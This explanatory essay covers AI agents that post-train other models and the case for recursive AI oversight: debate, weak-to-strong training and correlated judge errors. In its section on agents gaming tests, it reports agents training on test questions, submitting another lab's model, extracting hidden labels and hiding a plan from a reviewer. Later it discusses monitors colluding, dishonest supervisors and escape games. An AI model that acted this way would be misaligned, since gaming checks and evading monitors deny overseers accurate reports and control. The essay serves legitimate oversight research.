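
A teacher doesn't have to be able to do everything its student learns to do. The Sakana teacher is the clearest case. It was based on a model that failed 90% of the AIME problems, but its student ended up solving two-thirds of them. In every case, though, some correct information came from outside the teacher's own ability. The Sakana teacher had the solutions, the students of Lu and Liu's weak teachers also learned from real text, and the students in weak-to-strong training had learned most of what they needed beforehand.

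The teacher still needs some ability at the task. In weak-to-strong training, its labels must be right often enough to show what the task is, and the student would learn nothing from random labels. In the Sakana experiments, the teacher had to understand a solution well enough to explain it, which is easier than finding one but probably impossible for a model with no mathematical ability.

Researchers would find it much harder to establish whether a weak teacher can succeed on tasks where nobody has the answers. They can calculate the performance gap recovered only because they have correct labels to test against. Without those labels, it could be difficult to distinguish a student that has surpassed its teacher from one that has confidently learned its teacher's mistakes.

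## Models that run another model's training

The teachers in those experiments supplied labels, probabilities or explanations, and researchers decided nearly everything else. Developers now also use AI agents to run other models' training. The agent has to find or write the data, choose a method, fix whatever breaks, and decide from test results whether to continue or try something else.

### PostTrainBench

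*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can train another model. For each task, an agent got a small language model that had only been pre-trained, one benchmark to improve it on, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. The agent started without code, data or settings. It could not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model, and a language model checked for cheating. Pairing four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven benchmarks made 28 tasks.

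The overall score is an average over the benchmarks, with weights proportional to

1/(d − u),

where u is the untrained models' average score on a benchmark and d is the average score of the developers' own post-trained versions. The difference is 27.5 points for competition mathematics and 83.5 points for function calling (writing commands that other software can run). A point gained in competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained in function calling. With these weights, an agent's position between the untrained models' 7.5% and the developers' 51.1% equals the average share of the difference that it closed.

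Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the first results, from March 2026. It scored 23.2%, which is 36% of the way from the untrained models' score to that of the developers' versions. By November, according to public results reprinted in *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%, or 66% of the way, Claude Opus 4.8 32.9%, and Kimi K3 32.0%.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers' own versions |
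|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
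| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

A few examples in the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues explain that these models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored higher overall than the untrained models with examples, but only because of function calling. On the other six benchmarks taken together they did no better, despite a slight lead in science and creative writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are better evidence of successful training, because the models it trained beat the untrained models with examples on every benchmark. They still solved only 7.5% of the competition problems.

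Developers spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training, which makes their versions hard to match. But they want a model that can do many things, while each agent trained for a single benchmark, which gave the agents an advantage. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 Codex Max could bring Google's Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling, when Google's own version scored 67%.

### Do better solvers make better trainers?

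All these agents are far better at the tasks than the models they train. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly all the mathematics problems in Sun, Yeo and colleagues' study of flawed reasoning. The models it trained for PostTrainBench scored 45.5% on grade-school mathematics and 3.9% on competition problems. These scores are weak evidence of how well it teaches, because such small models may be unable to learn much more in ten hours. Comparing one agent with another is more informative.

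In the code-review study by Xiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by about 20 percentage points at writing correct programs. Yet on PostTrainBench's programming tasks, the models trained by GPT-5.5 scored 48.9%, and those trained by Opus 4.7 scored 42.1%. Repeated runs of one agent often differ by about 10 points on these tasks, so GPT-5.5's lead may be due to chance. Still, Opus 4.7's large lead at writing programs clearly didn't give it a similar lead at training models to write them.

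On the Chinese college-entrance questions used by Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 finished in that order, less than three points apart. They finished in the same order on PostTrainBench, with scores of 36.2%, 32.0% and 19.0%. With only three models, this is weak evidence of a correlation, and such small exam differences can hardly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4 on PostTrainBench.

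The software used to run a model also affects its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own program for running agents, but 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The difference can't come from the model's knowledge of mathematics and science, which was the same in both cases.

Practical knowledge of training can make up for some of an agent's weaknesses. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools that built in the habits of experienced engineers, such as checking that the training examples match the format of the test, trying a small run before a large one, and logging every result. With these tools, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker trainer, rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. This knowledge resembles the pedagogical content knowledge of human teachers, because a model can be excellent at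 mathematics without having it.

### Carrying out a plan and changing it

An agent can fail by carrying out a good plan badly or by sticking to a bad one. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to separate these failures. They counted switching the training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy, and fixing bugs, reformatting data and adjusting settings as execution.

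Lim and colleagues conclude that agents execute training reliably. The agents averaged 3.8 training attempts and 13.8 evaluations per run, diagnosed their own failures and improved on the untrained models on every benchmark. "Reliably" is a little generous because, by the researchers' count, 438 runs never started any training, but agents that did start could usually produce a working model.

The agents rarely changed strategy from one training attempt to the next, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1%). Their first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running agents, usually began by adjusting all of a model's parameters to imitate example answers, while Codex CLI usually trained a small add-on and left the rest of the model unchanged. Even in competition mathematics, where scores stayed close to zero, no program's agents changed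 strategy in more than 10.6% of transitions.

The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could identify the source of the data in fewer than half of the relevant attempts. A low rate is also not always a fault, since most attempts should probably refine the one before, and the agents that did change algorithm had mixed results. One raised its model's creative writing score from about 8% to 16.7%, but another made its model worse.

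Lim and colleagues then tested whether agents would change strategy more readily if they had more help. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice, and an evaluator that diagnosed each result and suggested what to do next. With this help, its average score on three benchmarks rose from 33.3% to 48.6%. The researchers closely examined one run per benchmark. Across those runs, the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 about strategy.

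The 21 suggestions repeated a few ideas. On the programming benchmark, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 evaluations. The agent wrote the reinforcement learning code but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants of its original approach. The evaluator and the agent were both Claude Opus 4.6, so the same model could recognise as evaluator that a strategy had stalled and still persist with it as agent.

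A person could change the agent's strategy with one instruction. For each of the three benchmarks, the researchers returned to the middle of a finished run, told the agent to switch to a particular alternative, and gave it the time left in the original run. The new branch always beat the original, by up to 17.44 points in grade-school mathematics. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it reaffirmed its existing strategy every time. Correcting the plan before training began didn't solve this rigidity, because the agent held on to the new plan just as firmly.

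The comparison covers only one run per benchmark, and the researchers chose both when to change course and what to do instead. It therefore shows that a better course was available, but not how often a human supervisor would find one.

The experiments also used an older model, Opus 4.6, which Lim and colleagues found more reliable in preliminary runs than Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The newer models either gave very different results from run to run or contaminated their training data, for example with test questions. They may handle strategy better or worse than Opus 4.6, but they were evidently not dependable trainers.

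Better software can make agents change strategy more often without human instructions. *TrainExplorer* starts by choosing candidate strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent then proposes each step, another carries it out, and a third assesses the result. The system changes only one part of the training at a time so that the effect is visible. With GLM-5.2 in every role, it scored 39.0% on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7% for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It changed strategy in 37.5% of transitions, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

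In a test on one of the four base models, removing the initial planning lowered performance by 5.3 points. Separating the roles may also have helped, since the agent that proposed the next step had not spent hours working on the last one.

### Claude agents as researchers

PostTrainBench measures agents against results that developers have already achieved. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on an open research problem, how to improve weak-to-strong training (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap.

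Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. Their best result closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's best attainable score (a "performance gap recovered" of 0.23). Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel, closed 97% of the gap within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each agent ran its own experiments and shared findings and code with the others. None had the correct labels, but each could send its predictions to a server any number of times and get back a score. The researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly. But the agents performed worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because it kept them from running a quick, small test of an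 idea before committing to it.

People therefore still helped choose the strategy, though only in outline. The comparison between the two researchers' 0.23 and the agents' 0.97 also favours the agents, because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. Unlimited submissions also let the agents adapt their methods to the test, so 0.97 probably overstates how well those methods would do on new data.

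One of the methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. Suppose that the teacher prefers reply A, and that it is right 70% of the time in cases like this, whichever reply is better. If the student's own estimate that A is better is only 20%, Bayes' rule gives

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37.

The student would therefore train on a label that leans towards B. This helps only if the student's own estimates contain useful information.

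Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's own preferences between replies seem to have been too weak to correct the labels, but the researchers suspect that they measured those preferences badly, and they had not yet tried better ways. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models. The agents' best method carried over to judging both mathematics and programming answers, but another carried over only to mathematics.

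### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small open models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, made-up claims, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each training method ran for about 30 minutes on one chip.

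The score combines three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. They then took the geometric mean, so a method has to work on all the benchmarks to score well. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

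The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance. The figure was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), and it was 82% for deception. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

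The rules barred the agents from training the models on answers from Claude or any other stronger model, so an agent could not teach good behaviour simply by demonstrating it. This restriction makes the experiment a fairer test of training ability than one where a strong agent can supply the answers. About three-quarters of the methods used the small model's own outputs, for example by selecting its better answers.

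Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who each took up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The researchers don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

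Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Human directions had helped in April, but the August agents all began by surveying published research, so they already had plenty of human ideas. The agents tended to settle on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But for two other failures they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better, which Opus 4.6 had seldom done on PostTrainBench. Short experiments and a shared leaderboard may have made the alternatives easier to compare.

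In a smaller study, the trainer was slightly weaker than its student. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158 on an index of general capability to Sonnet's 156. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, the unfinished version had already had some alignment training, and the 65% is the best of many attempts, measured on the same audit Sonnet was trying to improve the student's score on.

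Outside such experiments, people still steer much of the work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). These figures cover code in general, so they don't show how often people had to correct an agent's choice of training strategy. The same article reports DeepMind's finding that its own progress had not significantly sped up. In November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

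### Agents that game the test

Agents that train models also have to evaluate them, and some raise the score without improving the model. On PostTrainBench, an audit of the later agents flagged 23 cases of cheating. MiniMax M2.5 trained a model on all 448 questions of the science test, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5, after several failures, submitted Alibaba's own post-trained model in place of the one it was supposed to train. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the flagged cases, across 84 runs. In one case, it renamed functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot.

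Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results only partly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

The agents in Anthropic's April experiment cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could judge answers without using the teacher or the student. On the programming task, they judged answers by running the code. They also extracted hidden labels from the server by changing their answer to one test question and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues patched some of these weaknesses, but the agents found others.

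For the August experiment, the researchers hid the test examples and had a model review each method's code before training. A later check of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same checks might miss more cheating by an agent that was.

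An agent's report that training has succeeded is therefore poor evidence unless someone else controls the test. In all these experiments, people chose the goal and selected or built the benchmarks before the agents started. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare alignment failures often have no benchmark, so an agent has no score to improve.

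## The argument that each generation of AI can supervise the next

People set the tests for the AI agents that trained other models, but they may not be able to set such tests once AI does work that people can't evaluate. Several AI developers hope to address this with recursive oversight, in which each trusted AI system helps people supervise the next.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early version called recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent, A₁, by rating its work on tasks they can judge. A₁ then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them judge A₃, and so on. One example is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. Reading and rating every draft would take people too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier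 than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers by rating their work too.

Developers still plan along these lines. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes starting with an imperfect training signal, such as people's approval, using AI assistants to improve it, and repeating the process. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, argues that people need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. On this view, that model can then work on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so people don't have to do so directly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's priorities.

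### Five premises

For such a chain to work without people checking every step, five things have to be true.

1. As a system gets better at tasks, it gets better at judging them.
2. It can judge systems somewhat stronger than itself.
3. Errors do not build up along the chain.
4. Results on checkable tasks hold for tasks that nobody can check.
5. The supervisor reports what it finds.

If all five hold, people only have to make sure the first system is trustworthy. Leike and colleagues compare this to mathematical induction, which proves that a claim is true for the number 1 and that if it is true for one whole number, it is true for the next. The claim is then true for every whole number from 1 up. They proposed the scheme as a research direction that might fail, and did not settle whether errors accumulate.

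Not all supporters expect the chain to go on forever. In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's announcement *Introducing Superalignment*, a participant describing the team's plans expected such methods to contribute much to aligning roughly human-level research models, but saw no good reason to believe that they "would scale indefinitely".

### Do better systems become better judges?

Models that are better at a task are also better at judging it on average, as the comparisons of solvers and judges showed. The best objection is that training may improve a model's work much faster than its judgement. Training small models to solve mathematics problems had no consistent effect on how well they judged solutions, and the model that wrote by far the best olympiad proofs graded proofs only about as well as much weaker provers did. Pachocki gives a reason to expect more of this, observing that current methods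 generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. How well a model judges a research plan is harder to measure than whether it solved an equation. Each generation could therefore be much better than the last at producing research but only slightly better at judging it.

Developers can reply that they can train models to judge, instead of relying on judging to improve as a side effect. In the small experiments, training on verdicts improved judging at all three model sizes. But this training requires examples with known verdicts, which are scarcest for the work that people most need help evaluating.

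### Judging a stronger system

A supervisor that is better than its predecessor may still be too weak for the system it has to supervise. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much the difference matters. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player whose opponent is rated d points higher has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

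Players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player rated 400 points below their opponent is expected to score 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers measured models' general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A 400-point gap there means people would prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in 11.

Engels and colleagues then had models supervise each other, or try to evade supervision, in four games: finding a hidden traitor, judging a debate, detecting sabotaged code and containing an AI in a simulated escape. They rated each model separately as a supervisor and as an opponent.

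In their account, skill at such a game plotted against general capability gives a curve that is flat at both ends. A model below some threshold can't play at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above the threshold, skill rises until the model plays as well as anyone can, and then extra capability adds nothing. If a weak supervisor reaches that level, a stronger opponent can gain no further advantage over it. At noughts and crosses, for example, a competent child can draw with a supercomputer. A simple counting game showed the whole curve. In the four oversight games, more capable models were generally better supervisors, though only slightly better at detecting sabotaged code.

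The researchers used the fitted curves to estimate how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first supervisor, with the best number of intermediate steps. The estimates were 9.4% for the simulated escape, 10.0% for sabotaged code, 13.5% for the hidden traitor and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates fell as the gap widened.

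The researchers measured only single contests and calculated the results for full chains from them, and the opponents were ordinary models told to misbehave. The figures are therefore poor forecasts, but the model behind them is useful because it shows when intermediate steps help. The table below applies the same formula to an invented case in which the final system is 800 points stronger than the first supervisor, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill at both supervising and evading supervision. The left column gives the supervisor's advantage over an opponent of equal general capability.

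| Supervisor's advantage over an equal | One step of 800 points | Two steps of 400 | Four steps of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

Dividing the capability gap into smaller steps helps a lot when supervising is easier than doing the task, but does harm when the two are equally hard. The argument for recursive oversight therefore depends heavily on whether evaluating an answer is easier than producing one, which varies from task to task.

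Developers can influence this by choosing how supervision works. Engels and colleagues recommend arrangements in which supervisors start with an advantage and gain more from extra capability than their opponents do. Supervisors gained more in debate and the simulated escape, because more capable opponents were hardly any harder to supervise. With sabotaged code, supervisors started with an advantage, since even the strongest saboteurs won barely half the time against the weakest supervisors, but saboteurs improved faster as models became more capable. They improved mainly by producing sabotage that worked, and working sabotage from stronger models was no harder to detect.

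### Debate as help for a weaker judge

A weak judge can also get help from the strong systems. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. They reasoned that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of the early debate experiments. Debate helped both people and weaker models when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat judging alone. Some of the early success may therefore have come from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, which is useful but doesn't make the judge better at weighing evidence.

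Carro and colleagues ran their own test with 507 non-experts. Each participant chose between two statements about an obscure scientific or technical development, and those in the main condition then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time, and accuracy stayed close to 50%.

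This is an improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so a developer could use only the confident verdicts.

Debate helped models less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so their results are weak evidence about judging work beyond one's own ability. Gemma's result is more worrying because the debate misled the weaker judge.

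Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate works. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second copy of it argued that the answer was right or wrong, whichever it believed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed. Debate improved judging in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on an F1 score averaged over right and wrong answers. In one of the three, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

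In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. One judge that gained nothing, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said. These two conditions are a hypothesis based on only five pairings, but a developer could test for both before relying on a judge.

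In the successful pairings, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. Debate therefore let a weak judge use a stronger model's judgement, which is valuable, but the result is only as good as the critic.

Further argument may help some weak judges. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate during training, found that an extra rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge. The model trained with that judge became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two strong models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% and slightly worsened those of two stronger judges, though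 the comparison covers only one pair of strong models.

### Do errors build up?

Suppose each step of a chain succeeds 90% of the time. A chain of five steps then succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a chain of seven fails more often than not. For all five steps to succeed 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that every failure is final, but either assumption may be false. If one weakness caused all the failures, they would tend to happen together, and the chain could succeed up to 90% of the time. Later systems may also correct earlier mistakes, as students in weak-to-strong training sometimes do. Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents at each step and training some of them to look for mistakes.

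Using several judges would help a lot if their errors were independent. A majority of three judges who are each right 90% of the time would be right 97.2% of the time, and a chain of five such panels would succeed 87% of the time. But if all three judges make the same mistakes, the panel is no more accurate than a single judge.

Another reply is to keep the chain short. In Leike's 2026 version, people supervise AI systems only up to a human-level automated researcher, whose work they can still read and understand. This makes supervision much more likely to succeed in the part of the chain that people oversee. But the stronger systems that come afterwards still need supervision, and Leike leaves that problem to the automated researcher.

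### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models often make similar errors, and that the errors become more alike as models become more capable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who cite that result, measured what shared errors do to a panel of judges. They used five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, which made ten judges, and had them pick the better of two replies. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

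n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is just under five.

Shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. In one set of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of cases when every vote was treated as independent, but in only 52% under a sounder test.

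Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they supplied only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would make all the best judges look wrong at once. A panel that supplies less independent evidence can also still be more accurate. The three strong judges' majority was right 93.3% of the time, slightly more than the 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 that was equivalent to nearly four independent judges.

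Judges that are built differently can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. On some of these tasks, all the judges may simply have been stricter than the human raters, but a second judge would fail to catch that bias too.

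Carro and colleagues' results with panels of judges are consistent with this. Going from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When all the judges on a panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion didn't help, and judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. On panels of seven that mixed models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Human judges' votes combined better. Counting them in groups, weighted by confidence, gave 45.8% accuracy before the debate and 65.3% after it.

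A reader of Leike's essay argued that shared errors are a more serious obstacle to automated alignment research than lack of ability. Human scientists catch errors partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all overlook the same flaw. Using models from different developers is a reasonable precaution, but Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

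### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

Nearly all the evidence for recursive oversight comes from tasks with known answers, because researchers need the answers to tell whether supervision worked. Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles for this reason. They describe any benefit for research proposals or creative writing as a hypothesis they didn't test.

There are already signs that success doesn't always carry over from one kind of task to another. One of the best training methods that Anthropic's agents found in April failed on programming, even though people can check programming answers. Leike writes that Anthropic's team researching how to supervise AI concentrated on hard tasks without clear answers for much of 2025, made little progress on them, and doesn't really know why.

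Errors are also more dangerous where nobody can detect them. Anthropic's August 2026 report on automated researchers cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that people could miss mistakes in such work because human judgement is flawed. The agents in that report worked on failures that an objective benchmark could measure, and the report presents this kind of work as comparatively safe to automate.

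Anthropic replies that developers could start with the measurable problems. If agents find much better ways to train strong models under weak supervision, developers could use those methods to train models that evaluate less clear-cut work. This may be the best available approach, but it assumes that the methods would also work where there are no answers to check against, which is the point in dispute. Leike adds that agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results. Replication would catch flukes, but not a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

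*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI review should assist human understanding, not replace it. It argues that without a research breakthrough, there is no reason to accept AI review as adequate by itself. This is a stricter standard than people apply to most delegated work, but it is reasonable where a single undetected failure could be catastrophic. The drawback is that it limits AI research to what people can follow.

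### Able to supervise, but willing?

A supervisor must also report the flaws it finds. One that finds 90 of 100 flaws but reports only 45 is less useful than one that finds 60 and reports them all. Developers see only the reports, so they may mistake the first supervisor's dishonesty for a lack of ability, or not notice a problem at all.

Greater ability doesn't make a model more honest. Leike writes that it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Claude that was just as smart. Training can also encourage dishonesty by accident. Anthropic compares a model trained by a weaker supervisor to a student whose teacher is less intelligent. The student may learn to give answers that earn high marks even when the student knows they are flawed. If each generation of AI supervises the next, that model becomes the next supervisor, and its reports may also earn high marks despite flaws it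 knows about.

Average success rates are also misleading when a supervisor is unwilling to do its job. Anthropic warns that a monitor's failures might be concentrated in the cases where the system it watches is misbehaving, for instance because the two are colluding. A monitor that was right 99% of the time in tests could then fail in most of the cases that matter. Two copies of one model would have the most obvious opportunity to collude, but any supervisor that shared the other system's aims would have a reason to. Debate has the same weakness because it assumes that the debaters really oppose each other.

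The best reply is that developers can test and train for honesty as well as ability. Anthropic has one model try to provoke bad behaviour in another while a third judges the result. Leike reports that, by this measure, models from several developers became much better behaved during 2025, and that fairly simple training brought one serious kind of misbehaviour close to zero. This is evidence that willingness can improve along with capability. But the auditor and the judge are also AI systems, and a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Leike thinks such recognition had only a small effect on the results, and calls the measure the best available but very imperfect.

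Another way to check a supervisor's honesty is to look at how it reached its verdict. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable, because models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Anthropic suggests also monitoring a model's internal activations, which are harder for the model to control, but monitors built from artificial examples of bad behaviour may miss real cases. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much monitoring can be trusted, and writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.
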